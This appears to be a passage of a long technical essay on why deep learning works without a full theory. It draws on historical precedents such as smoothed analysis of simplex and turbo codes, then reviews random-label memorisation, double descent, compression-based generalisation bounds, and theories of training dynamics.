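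Spielman and Teng studied a version of simplex that follows the outline of the shape's shadow on a flat surface, so it takes at most as many steps as the shadow has corners. A deliberately hard problem like Klee and Minty's can give the shadow exponentially many corners, but Spielman and Teng proved that with random errors the shadow has only a polynomial number on average.

The proof was a breakthrough, but its bound was absurdly large. It was proportional to σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶, for d variables and n constraints. With 10 variables and 20 constraints, d⁵⁵n⁸⁶ alone is more than 10¹⁶⁶, although the shape those constraints define has at most 184,756 corners.

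After two decades of improvements by others, *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reduced the main term to σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4). Earlier proofs had relied on errors in the data to prevent an awkward shadow, but Bach and Huiberts let the algorithm choose the shadow's direction partly at random. Making the errors a hundred times smaller now multiplies the bound by 10, compared with 10⁶⁰ under the 2001 formula. They also proved that no simplex method can have a better dependence on σ, apart from logarithmic factors.

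Heiko Röglin, a computer scientist at Bonn, told Quanta Magazine that this was "the first really convincing explanation" of the method's efficiency. But in the same month, *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025), which Huiberts co-wrote, argued that smoothed analysis describes the wrong problems. In most practical problems, fewer than 0.1 percent of the entries are non-zero, but the random errors that smoothed analysis adds make every entry non-zero. If the errors affect only the non-zero entries, Klee and Minty's trap still works against one well-known rule. The theory also seems to suggest that less precise data should make the method faster, but software manuals advise users to supply the most precise data they can.

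Bach and colleagues read solver code and manuals and interviewed developers before choosing their assumptions. They then proved a polynomial bound for a simplex method with features of real software, such as small tolerances for violating a constraint and deliberate random changes to the constraints' limits. This is a useful warning for anyone theorising about neural networks, because a correct theorem about a simplified algorithm may miss the adjustments that make the real one work.

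Smoothed analysis, which came out of the simplex puzzle, has since helped researchers study methods for clustering data and planning delivery routes. It has done much less for simplex itself. Quanta Magazine reports that the 2025 result has no immediate practical applications, and nobody has proved the roughly proportional growth that users see.

### Codes that came too close to the limit

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy communication channel has a maximum rate at which people can send data with as few errors as they like, but he didn't provide a practical code that reached it. Engineers fell well short for decades. Then in 1993 *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding*, by Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima, reported simulations of "turbo codes" that came within 0.7 decibels of the limit, using about 17 percent more energy per bit than the theoretical minimum.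 MIT News quotes the researcher Muriel Médard as saying that people "almost laughed them out of the room," and reports that the three had found the codes largely by trial and error.

A turbo code sends the message with two sets of check bits, the second calculated after shuffling the message. The receiver has a decoder for each set. The first decoder estimates how likely each message bit is to be a 1, then passes the second decoder only the new evidence from its own check bits. The second does the same in return, and this repeats, for 18 rounds in the best simulation. Sometimes the errors increased from round to round, so Berrou and colleagues scaled down the exchanged evidence using a formula with a hand-picked constant of 0.15, a kind of fix that is also common in training neural networks.

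Information theorists later noticed that the procedure was a case of belief propagation, an algorithm that the AI researcher Judea Pearl had published in 1982. This was progress, but it didn't explain the performance. Pearl had proved that his algorithm works on networks without loops, and turbo codes have loops. *Turbo decoding as an instance of Pearl's "belief propagation" algorithm* therefore concluded that an explanation was "still lacking".

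The survey *Channel Coding* describes the theory that followed. Because the shuffling is random and the codes are long, short loops are rare, so evidence seldom returns quickly to where it started and the loop-free calculation is a good approximation. Tom Richardson, Rüdiger Urbanke and colleagues developed density evolution, which calculates how the distribution of the decoder's estimates changes from one round to the next. Robert Gallager had invented a related type of code around 1960, but almost everyone had forgotten it. For a very long code of this type, density evolution gives a noise threshold below which the errors disappear.

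Engineers could now compare designs by calculating their thresholds. One resulting code had a theoretical threshold within 0.0045 decibels of Shannon's limit. Another came within 0.040 decibels in simulation, which means it needed less than 1 percent more energy than the limit. This progress took less than a decade. Codes of both types went into communication standards, and the same framework covers algorithms for speech recognition and for tracking moving objects. Turbo codes are the best precedent here for a productive theory gap, but Shannon's theory came 45 years before their invention, so engineers already knew exactly how much improvement was left.

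### Anaesthetics and superconductors

Surgeons began using ether widely after a public demonstration in Boston in 1846. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton each found that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient or animal needs. The pattern holds over a very wide range of strengths, and for most of the twentieth century it encouraged researchers to look for the explanation in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also inhibit a firefly protein in a test tube with no membrane present, at concentrations that track their strength in animals. The pattern had probably led researchers to look in the wrong place.

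Biologists have since identified proteins that particular anaesthetics act on. Mice with a single change in one such protein, for example, are much less sensitive to propofol, while ketamine mainly affects a different protein. As of 2025, almost 180 years after the Boston demonstration, scientists still did not agree on how these effects lead to unconsciousness. Meanwhile, doctors made anaesthesia far safer, largely through better drugs, training and monitoring.

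High-temperature superconductors are a more recent case. A superconductor carries current without resistance. In 1957, 46 years after the discovery of superconductivity, John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained the materials then known with a theory in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found superconductivity at about 35 kelvin in a copper-based ceramic, and within a year other researchers had passed 90 kelvin, warm enough for cooling with cheap liquid nitrogen. Physicists agree that electrons form pairs in these materials too, and many suspect that magnetism binds them. Companies already make the materials into tape for powerful magnets, even though physicists still disagreed in 2025 about what binds the pairs.

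Both fields learned a great deal, and trying to understand copper-based superconductors gave physics new experimental methods and new problems. But decades of practical importance and hard work did not produce the agreed theory that LeCun's history would lead us to expect eventually.

### The cases people remember

LeCun and Simon and colleagues chose their examples because a famous science came out of them, so the examples can't show how often unexplained success leads to new science. Measuring that would require a list of techniques that worked without explanation, drawn up before anyone knew what became of them. Adding anaesthetics and superconductors to the examples shows that new science isn't guaranteed, but not how often it follows.

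LeCun's "almost always" also leaves out technologies that theory made possible. Radio is on his list because it came before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves before Heinrich Hertz produced any. Albert Einstein described the process behind the laser in 1917, more than forty years before anyone built one.

Judging cases too early creates a bias in the other direction. Someone assessing the steam engine in 1840 would have found a neglected book by Carnot and little practical benefit from it, and might have counted it as a failure. Superconductivity would have looked just as bad in 1950. Research on anaesthetics and the copper-based materials may also need more time, but a research agenda whose results might take another century is hard to recommend on practical grounds.

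In the cases that did better, finding a simplified version of the problem that kept the puzzling behaviour and could still be solved seems to have mattered more than precise measurement. Steam engineers measured coal, but anaesthetists could also measure doses, and physicists can very accurately measure the temperature at which a superconductor loses its resistance. Carnot's simplified version was an ideal engine, Prandtl's was a thin layer of air, and Richardson and Urbanke's was infinitely long codes. For the copper-based superconductors, even the standard simplified model has proved extremely hard to solve. Anaesthesia has the additional problem that there is no agreed theory of consciousness, so researchers can't fully specify what the drugs take away.

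Older theory helped in all the successful cases, which suggests that a working device isn't enough by itself. Deep learning has some of the same advantages. Its equations are known, as they were for flight, and researchers can test a prediction by running a program, as coding theorists did. But it has no limit as definite as Shannon's to show how much better a network could be. Its theorists also need a simplified description of real data, and a convenient one can easily leave out what matters, as happened with the simplex method.

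## Why do networks that can memorise their training data still work on new data?

Learning theory could give only a very weak guarantee for Nielsen's digit reader because the guarantee had to cover every network that 23,860 parameters can describe. The guarantee would be stronger if training could reach only a small share of those networks. Breiman's effective number of parameters would then be small, and a network that did well on its training data would also do well on new data, because it would have too little capacity to memorise.

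### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether networks have enough capacity to memorise their training data. They replaced the labels on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes such as frogs and trucks, with labels chosen at random. Nothing in the pictures helps to predict these labels, so a network can get them right only by memorising them. They trained four ordinary networks on the random labels and again on the true ones, without the usual measures against overfitting. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network got right.

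| Network | Parameters | Random labels, training | Random labels, test | True labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 10.48 | 52.39 |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34 | 10.61 | 50.51 |

All four networks fitted 100 percent of the true training labels and almost as many of the random ones. On test pictures, the networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing, which gets 10 percent. The learning rate and all other settings stayed the same, and memorising the random labels took longer only by a small factor.

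The networks also fitted the labels when the team scrambled each picture's pixels differently or replaced the pictures with noise. They learned these images faster than they learned random labels on real photographs, possibly because noise images differ from one another more than two photographs of frogs do. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels without any tuning. As the team randomised more of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them, but their test error rose steadily towards 90 percent. They had evidently learned from the labels that were still true and memorised the rest.

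With random labels, small Inception made no mistakes on the training pictures and got 90.22 percent of the test pictures wrong, a gap of about 90 percentage points. With true labels the gap was 14.25 points. Any guaranteed upper limit on this gap that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and the number of pictures must be the same for both runs. To hold for random labels, it must be at least 90 points, which makes it almost useless for true labels.

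Learning theory's standard measures of a model family don't explain why networks that can memorise their training data work on new data. Rademacher complexity is roughly how well the best member of the family can match random labels, and for these networks it is close to its maximum of 1. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way, and for large networks it is also far too big to give a useful guarantee. Restricting the family to networks that training can reach doesn't help either, because training can reach networks that memorise random labels.

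Engineers commonly guard against overfitting by adding cropped copies of the pictures to the training data, penalising large weights or switching off random units during training. The first two together raised small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 percent, so they help but leave most of its accuracy unexplained.

Memorising doesn't take an especially large network either. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels for n examples with d inputs each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, which they cropped to 2,352 numbers each, that is 102,352 parameters, about a sixteenth as many as small Inception has.

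In the last column of the table, small Inception does 33 points better on new pictures than the plain network with three hidden layers, although the two have similar numbers of parameters and both fit the training data perfectly. Inception is a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture, while a plain network has to learn about each position separately. An explanation of generalisation has to account for why this difference matters so much, which a general argument that large networks are harmless cannot do.

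### The second descent

Statistics textbooks teach that error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. A model that is too small misses real patterns, one that is too large fits noise in the training data, and the best size lies in between.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to larger models. Past the bottom of the U, error on new data rises to a sharp peak at what they call the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit every training example. For larger models, training error stays at zero while error on new data falls again, typically below the bottom of the U. They named this shape double descent.

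One of their experiments used random features, the method behind Rahimi and Recht's prizewinning paper. It resembles a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. When the model was trained on 10,000 handwritten digits, its error on new digits peaked at 10,000 features, where it could not classify them at all. With more features it recovered and eventually beat the best of the small models.

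For an ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits, the threshold was at about 40,000 parameters (the number of images times the number of outputs), or about 50 hidden units. By the same rule, Nielsen's digit reader, trained on 50,000 images, would reach the threshold at about 630 hidden units, so even his version with 100 is below the peak, in the range the textbook account describes.

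At the threshold, essentially one setting of the parameters fits the data, and it usually has large weights. In larger models, infinitely many settings fit, and training can end at one with smaller weights. Suppose a model has to produce the number 2 by adding up its weights. If it has one weight, that weight must be 2. If it has two, gradient descent starting from zero moves both equally and stops when each is 1. The size of the solution, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weights, falls from 2 to 1.41. With four weights, each stops at 0.5 and the size is 1. Lafon and Thomas (2024) prove in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* that gradient descent with small enough steps finds the smallest solution in any linear model of this kind.

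In more realistic models, a smaller solution tends to be a smoother function. Belkin and colleagues fitted a curve through ten points using 40 random features and then 4,000. Their measure of the solution's size fell from about 695 to about 159, and the curve became visibly smoother.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the peak in modern deep networks. On CIFAR-10 with 15 percent of the labels deliberately wrong, test error peaked as they widened the network, and also as they trained a single network for longer. Sometimes more training data made the result worse. They connected these findings through effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. The peak occurs where this number is close to the number of training examples. Training for longer raises the effective complexity, which can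 move a network past the peak. Adding data can move it back to the peak, because there are more examples to fit.

Effective model complexity is the kind of number Breiman asked for, but researchers can only find it by training networks and seeing what they can fit. It locates the peak but doesn't explain why the solutions beyond it are good. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the peak generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, so it is also something of an edge case.

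The peak may have more to do with relying on a single network than with network size. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. The best possible prediction for such labels gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10 percent, which produces a loss of 2.303. At the peak, ordinary networks were confident in wrong answers. Their average loss was 8.659, which means they typically gave the correct label a probability of about 0.02 percent.

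Cheng and Spiegel then added noise to the training procedure so that it moved among networks compatible with the data, and averaged the predictions of ten snapshots from each of eight runs. The averaged predictions had a loss of 2.303, and the peak disappeared. They still describe double descent in deep networks as not well understood.

### Wilson's polynomial

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He accepts that much about deep learning is still unexplained, but argues that harmless memorisation, double descent and the success of overparameterised models all occur in other methods too, and that decades-old theory accounts for them.

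The history supports him on double descent. Physicists had described it in simple neural networks by about 1990, as Loog, Viering and colleagues noted in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020). Belkin and colleagues also found the curve in random forests, which average many decision trees and are not neural networks.

Wilson's explanation is based on what he calls soft inductive biases. An engineer can try to prevent overfitting with a hard restriction, such as allowing only straight lines, but this fails when the true relationship is not linear. A soft bias allows every solution but favours simpler ones, so the model becomes complicated only when the data require it.

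His example is a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on up to a high power, trained to minimise

loss = misfit to the data + γ⁰w₀² + γ¹w₁² + γ²w₂² + …

where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 on x adds 2 to the loss, while the same coefficient on x¹⁵ adds 32,768. When the data lie on a line, the cheapest solution is that line, however many higher powers are available. When the data are pure noise and the misfit counts heavily enough, the polynomial uses the expensive powers and fits the noise. With powers up to 150, Wilson's polynomial does both, just as small Inception did.

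He also compared three polynomials on problems of varying difficulty: one of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with the graduated penalty. The penalised one matched or beat the others at every amount of training data. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a post by Nakkiran and his co-authors on the blog Windows on Theory, had already shown a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passed through every training point and still stayed close to the true curve.

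Wilson uses a Gaussian process for the experiment with partly random labels. This method assigns a probability to each function in an enormous family, usually favouring smooth ones, and updates those probabilities using the data. It reaches zero training error on CIFAR-10 however many labels are altered, but its accuracy on new pictures declines gradually as more are altered. A linear model with random features reproduces double descent.

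So neither effect is peculiar to neural networks, but other methods that show the same effects can still perform much worse. Zhang and colleagues had tried a closely related smooth method on CIFAR-10's raw pixels. It also fitted every training label, but it got 46 percent of the test pictures wrong, against 14.25 percent for small Inception. When they passed the pictures through a convolutional network with random, untrained detectors before applying the method, the error fell to 17 percent. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the way a network represents pictures. Wilson agrees that representation sets neural networks apart, because they learn for themselves which pictures count as similar.

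### Counting bits

Wilson also offers a guarantee, called the countable hypothesis bound, which doesn't depend on how much a model family can fit. For an error between 0 and 1, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, h is the trained network, and P(h) is a weight chosen for h before anyone sees the data. The weights of all possible networks must sum to at most 1.

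The proof slightly changes the classical argument that Barak describes. That argument allows every network in the family the same chance of failure, while this one gives each network h its own share, P(h) × δ. For any single network, the chance of a gap larger than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to the network's share and solving for t gives the square root in the formula. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the guarantee holds for all the networks at once, including the one training selects.

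The weights can favour networks that fit into small computer files. If a network compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C × ln 2 + 2 × ln C. Take 50,000 examples, 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05) and a network that compresses to 10,000 bits:

√((6,931 + 18 + 3) / 100,000) ≈ 0.26

The network's true error is then at most about 26 percentage points above its training error, however many parameters it had before compression.

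The formula is useless without compression. A network with 1.6 million 32-bit parameters takes up 51.2 million bits, which makes the square root about 19. The square root falls below 1 only if the whole network fits into about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes), which is less than a tenth of a bit per parameter.

The guarantee distinguishes real labels from random ones. If a network has memorised random labels, all 50,000 can be recovered from the network and the pictures. With ten equally likely classes, each label takes about 3.3 bits, so the network can almost never be compressed below about 166,000 bits. The square root is then at least 1.07, which makes the guarantee empty, as it should be for random labels. Rademacher complexity fails to make this distinction because it has the same value for both kinds of label.

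PAC-Bayes bounds can improve on the simple formula by covering a spread of good networks instead of a single one. If many nearby settings of the parameters work equally well, it takes fewer bits to specify their neighbourhood than one exact setting. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, including himself. It guarantees with 95 percent confidence that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10. To get the same guarantee from the simple formula, even a network with no training errors would have to fit into about 4,000 bits, or half a kilobyte.

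Wilson reports that similar bounds now cover language models with billions of parameters. The proofs had to account for the dependence between neighbouring pieces of text and for a loss that has no upper limit. Some of the bounds become tighter as models grow, because larger models can be compressed more after training. The extension is impressive, but many language models are not overparameterised, so the original puzzle is less acute for them. The bounds also concern how well a model predicts text like its training text, not whether its answers are true.

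The guarantee is weaker when labels are noisy. Suppose a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels are random and a network fits every label. Even someone who already knew every picture's true class would need about 1.25 bits per picture, or about 62,500 bits in total, to record the noise. The simple formula then allows the true error to be about 66 percentage points above the training error, although the lowest possible error on such labels is 18 percent. Collecting more data doesn't narrow the allowed gap, because the noise to memorise grows just as fast. The guarantee is no longer empty here, but it falls well short of explaining why fitting noise does so little harm.

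### What the guarantee leaves out

To do Wilson's calculation, someone has to train a network, compress it and put the file size into a formula. If the file is small, the network will generalise, but the formula doesn't explain why training found a network that compresses so well. Nor could anyone have used it before training to predict that small Inception would beat the plain network by 33 points.

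Wilson argues that these networks generalise because, among all the parameter settings that fit the data, those that compress well fill a much larger volume, so almost any search will land on one. He cites experiments in which researchers chose parameters at random until they found a network with low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained with stochastic gradient descent. This suggests that the training rule is not essential to generalisation, although random guessing is far too slow for large networks. We would then need to explain why the architecture makes compressible solutions so common, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks favour them more strongly.

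A second limitation is that a network can generalise well without compressing. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved a failure of this kind for a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs. Each example has a short part that reliably indicates its class and a very long part that is noise. After training, the classifier gives the correct class of each training example a score of about 36, where any score above zero counts as right. The reliable part contributes 4, and the other 32 comes from memorising that example's noise. On a new example, the noise matches nothing in the weights, so the score is about 4 and the answer is still right.

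Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example produces a sample just as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. But each reversed example scores about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. Uniform convergence, the principle behind most guarantees in learning theory, requires every classifier that training might produce to have about the same error on every typical sample as on new data. The reversed sample is typical, but the classifier's error is 100 percent on it and close to zero on new data. Any guarantee based on uniform convergence must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points, even if it covers only classifiers that generalise well.

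Nagarajan and Kolter extend the result to PAC-Bayes bounds. The memorised noise has no short description, so the classifier can't be compressed. Deleting the noise weights leaves a tiny classifier with an excellent guarantee, but that guarantee doesn't cover the original. The same concern applies to the 16.6 percent result, which is also for a compressed version of a network. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals and that the newer language-model bounds don't need this kind of compression. He is right that a guarantee for a usable network is valuable, but it doesn't explain why the original network worked.

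The example is artificial, but Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar problem in ordinary networks. They trained a network on handwritten digits with different amounts of data and calculated several published bounds based on the size of its weights. Multiplying the data by 16 cut the test error by about 70 percent, but the bounds became more than six times larger. These runs updated the network after every example, and the problem was less severe with larger batches. They suspect that deep networks are like their classifier, simple overall but with tiny irregularities around the training examples.

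### Simple in what language?

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use "benign interpolation" to mean fitting the training data perfectly and still generalising well. Researchers usually explain this by saying that training favours the simplest solution, as Occam's razor recommends. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the more philosophical objection that this explanation gets its credibility from an older result about something else.

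The classical theorems concern the richness of a whole family of models, so a small family of very complicated models gets the same guarantee as a small family of simple ones. A family can also be rich even if each member looks simple. For example, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, but with the right α they can fit any labels on any number of well-chosen points. Modern explanations instead concern the simplicity of a single trained network. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects this kind of simplicity with generalisation, and they think people have been using the word "simple" in place of the missing proof.

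The usefulness of the countable hypothesis bound still depends on the data, even though the bound applies to an individual network and is tighter for one that can be described in a short file. The theorem holds for any way of assigning files to networks, as long as it is chosen in advance. A scheme could give the shortest files to the most irregular networks, and the guarantee would be just as valid. There are few short files, so one is unlikely to fit 50,000 labels by luck. The bound becomes useful only if networks that fit real photographs have short files under the chosen scheme, which, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, is an assumption about photographs.

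An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a plausible measure of simplicity, the size of the solution, can mislead. They fitted handwritten digits with a linear method that selects the smallest solution. Its size was about 220 and its test error was 1.2 percent. When they first processed the images with a standard filter, the size grew to about 390, but the error fell to 0.6 percent. The larger solution did better because the filter had changed the inputs that the weights applied to.

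Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to fill the gap. Perhaps the world is simple, though this is a very strong claim to base on the success of image classifiers. Perhaps the way people collect and sort data makes it simple, which is plausible for CIFAR-10 but less so for text from the internet. Or perhaps particular preferences suit particular kinds of data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue for an explanation of the third kind, based on statistical regularities in natural images. There is also evidence that the preferences of standard networks suit images better than tables of numbers.

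The local explanation seems the most promising because researchers can test it by changing a specific regularity in the pictures and seeing whether the advantage of convolutional networks changes too. It also fits Zdeborová's view that a theory must address the architecture, the algorithm and the data together. But accepting it means giving up hope of one principle that covers every kind of data.

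### What the puzzle was good for

Wilson is right that learning theory already had a guarantee that distinguishes between a network that has learned and one that has only memorised. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which such large networks are simple, but compressed size is such a measure. The claim that these effects are unique to deep learning has also been refuted.

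This progress depended on the random-label experiment, however. The countable hypothesis bound had been available for decades, but many researchers still judged a model's complexity by counting its parameters. Random labels gave them an easy test that any proposed explanation has to pass, and they have since used it to discard measures that looked reasonable in theory. The puzzle also led mathematicians to study when fitting noise is harmless. In 2020 Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out conditions for this in linear regression, one of the oldest methods in statistics.

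The practical returns are smaller. Engineers were already building networks large enough to fit all their training data before anyone explained why such networks work on new data, and a guarantee available only after training can't help them choose which network to build. Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), spends several chapters tightening guarantees but ends with a way to estimate a trained network's error from unlabelled data. This estimate has a weaker guarantee than a worst-case bound but is very close to the true error.

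## How much of the training process can theory predict?

Wilson's guarantee applies to a trained network and doesn't explain how gradient descent produced it. A theory of the training process would explain what a network learns first, how long each part takes, and why training succeeds at one learning rate and fails at another. Theorists can now predict all of this exactly for some networks that are too simple to be useful. For small networks of the kinds people use, they can closely predict the path training takes if they keep measuring the network's loss along the way.

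### Strong patterns first

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them, so each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A single layer could compute anything the whole network can, but the network trains differently because the weights of successive layers multiply one another, so how fast one layer learns depends on the others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found formulas for the whole course of training in some of these networks.

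The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output. If the two weights are a and b, the output is ab times the input. Suppose the right answer is s times the input, where s is the strength of the relationship. The loss is then ½(s − ab)², and gradient descent with tiny steps changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Weights that start out equal stay equal. The product u = ab changes at the rate a × db/dt + b × da/dt, which is (a² + b²)(s − ab). With equal weights, a² and b² are both u, so

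du/dt = 2u(s − u)

When u is close to zero, so is its rate of change, and a network with small starting weights learns almost nothing at first. Learning speeds up as u grows, then slows down as u approaches s. Starting from u₀, the product reaches half of s at time

t = ln((s − u₀)/u₀) / 2s

If both start at 0.001, a relationship of strength 3 reaches half its final strength at time 1.33, and one of strength 1 does so at time 3.45. At time 1.33, the weaker one has reached only 1.4 percent of its final strength. The stronger relationship is learned first only because the network has two layers. In a network with a single weight w, the weight would change at a rate of s − w, where s is the relationship's strength, and both relationships would reach half their final strength at about 0.69.

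Real data contains many relationships at once. Saxe and colleagues separated them with singular value decomposition, which rewrites the correlations between inputs and outputs as a sum of independent patterns, each with its own strength. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the patterns, the network learns each pattern independently, following the equation above. The team tested this on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, related like the branches of a family tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights, which don't line up with the patterns, still came close to the predicted curves. So did a network with curved functions, though Saxe and colleagues warned that the match probably depends on the task.

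In tree-like data, the broadest distinctions are the strongest patterns, so a network learns them before the finer ones. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), later work by Saxe and others found that deep linear networks qualitatively reproduce much of how infants' concepts develop, including this progress from broad categories to narrow ones. This qualitative match is weaker evidence than a numerical prediction, but it is an example of applying an idea about neural networks to human learning.

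The linear case also gives a partial answer to Breiman's question about poor local minima. Saxe and colleagues point out that every local minimum in these networks has the lowest possible loss. Every other point where the loss surface is level is a saddle, from which the loss falls in some direction. The order in which a network learns patterns may also help it generalise. If real patterns are stronger than accidental ones, the network learns the real ones first, and stopping early leaves out much of the noise. Simon and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis.

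### Networks too wide to change

A second simplification keeps the curved functions and makes the layers extremely wide. Suppose a network sums the contributions of n hidden units and divides by √n, which keeps the output at a reasonable size as n grows. Shifting one unit's weight by a small amount then changes the output by only about 1/√n times that amount. But if every unit's weight shifts by 1/√n in a helpful direction, the output changes by about n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. With 10,000 units, each weight needs to move only about 0.01 to produce that change, and with a million units, about 0.001.

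Over such short distances, the curve that relates the output to the weights is practically straight. A theorist can therefore replace the network with an approximation:

output ≈ starting output + slope × change in weights

The slope is still a complicated function of the input picture, but the output now depends linearly on the weights. Training therefore becomes a form of linear regression, which mathematicians know how to solve.

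The solution depends on a quantity called the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its value for two pictures is a sum over the network's parameters. Each term is the slope of the output with respect to one parameter at the first picture, multiplied by the corresponding slope at the second. The sum measures how much a training step on one picture changes the output for the other. In an ordinary network the kernel changes throughout training, but in an extremely wide one it keeps its starting value.

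For example, suppose all the outputs start at 0 and training on a single picture raises its output to 1. If the kernel between this picture and a second one is half the kernel between the first picture and itself, the second picture's output ends up at 0.5. With more training pictures, the calculation means solving a set of linear equations.

The kernel depends on the architecture, so theorists can work out which functions a particular design will learn easily. Simon and colleagues report that theorists who also account for the structure of the data can accurately predict these networks' average error on new examples. The same theory reproduces double descent.

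The theory's great weakness is that its hidden units respond to a picture after training almost exactly as they did before, when their weights were random. The network fits the data by recombining random detectors and never learns better ones, so the theory tends to overestimate how many examples a real network needs. It may still suit fine-tuning, a common task in which engineers train a finished language model further for a particular purpose. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning changes the model in a nearly linear way.

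### Lazy and rich training

Factors other than great width can also keep weights from moving. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with a "student" network that learns from the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network, and Simon and colleagues have repeated the experiment. The teacher has three hidden units, each responding to inputs along its own direction in a plane. The student has 200 hidden units, and a number α multiplies its output.

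With α at 0.1, the student's weights grew a great deal and clustered around the teacher's directions. With α at 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. At the larger α, the same shift in the weights changes the student's output 300 times as much, so the student can fit the answers before its hidden units change noticeably. Chizat and colleagues called this kind of training "lazy", and researchers call the kind seen at the smaller α "rich".

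The network with two weights can also be lazy. Saxe and colleagues showed that a² − b² stays constant during training. If a starts at 10 and b at 0, the network learns a relationship of strength 1 by raising b to 0.1, while a moves only to 10.0005. Throughout, a² + b² stays close to 100, so u approaches its target at a rate of about 100(s − u) and gets halfway at about time 0.007, however strong the relationship is. Training is quick and easy to analyse, but the network no longer learns strong patterns first. The scale of the starting weights therefore determines whether the network has this preference.

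In the wide network, theorists can restore feature learning by dividing the output by n instead of √n. Each weight must then move by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network grows. This version has practical uses, such as learning rates that transfer from small models to large ones, but its equations are much harder to solve. Researchers have exact results only for special cases. In 2025, for example, several groups worked them out for networks with one hidden layer whose curved function is squaring. Researchers have also proved that networks that learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods when the right answer depends on only a few directions in the data. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no single framework connects these cases.

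Most of this work relies on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are rough approximations to infinitely large ones. They say the hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that nobody could get in any other way.

### Steps that ought to fail

Both kinds of solution usually assume tiny steps. To see what happens with larger ones, take a bowl-shaped loss, ½Sx², where S is the curvature. Its slope at x is Sx, so with a learning rate of η each step gives

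new x = (1 − ηS) × old x

If the curvature S is 20 and the step size η is 0.09, each step multiplies the position x by −0.8. x crosses to the other side of the bowl at every step but gets closer to the bottom, and after ten steps it is at about a tenth of its original distance. If η is 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, and after ten steps x is more than six times as far from the bottom as it was at the start. The boundary between the two outcomes is S = 2/η.

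The curvature of a network's loss varies with direction, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. In textbook theory, the learning rate η should be low enough that the sharpness stays below 2/η, since each step is then certain to lower the loss.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks using the full training set at every step and measured the sharpness. It rose until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 and the weights began to oscillate in growing swings. The loss spiked about 215 steps later. Training would have diverged on the bowl, but the network recovered and its loss continued to fall unevenly.

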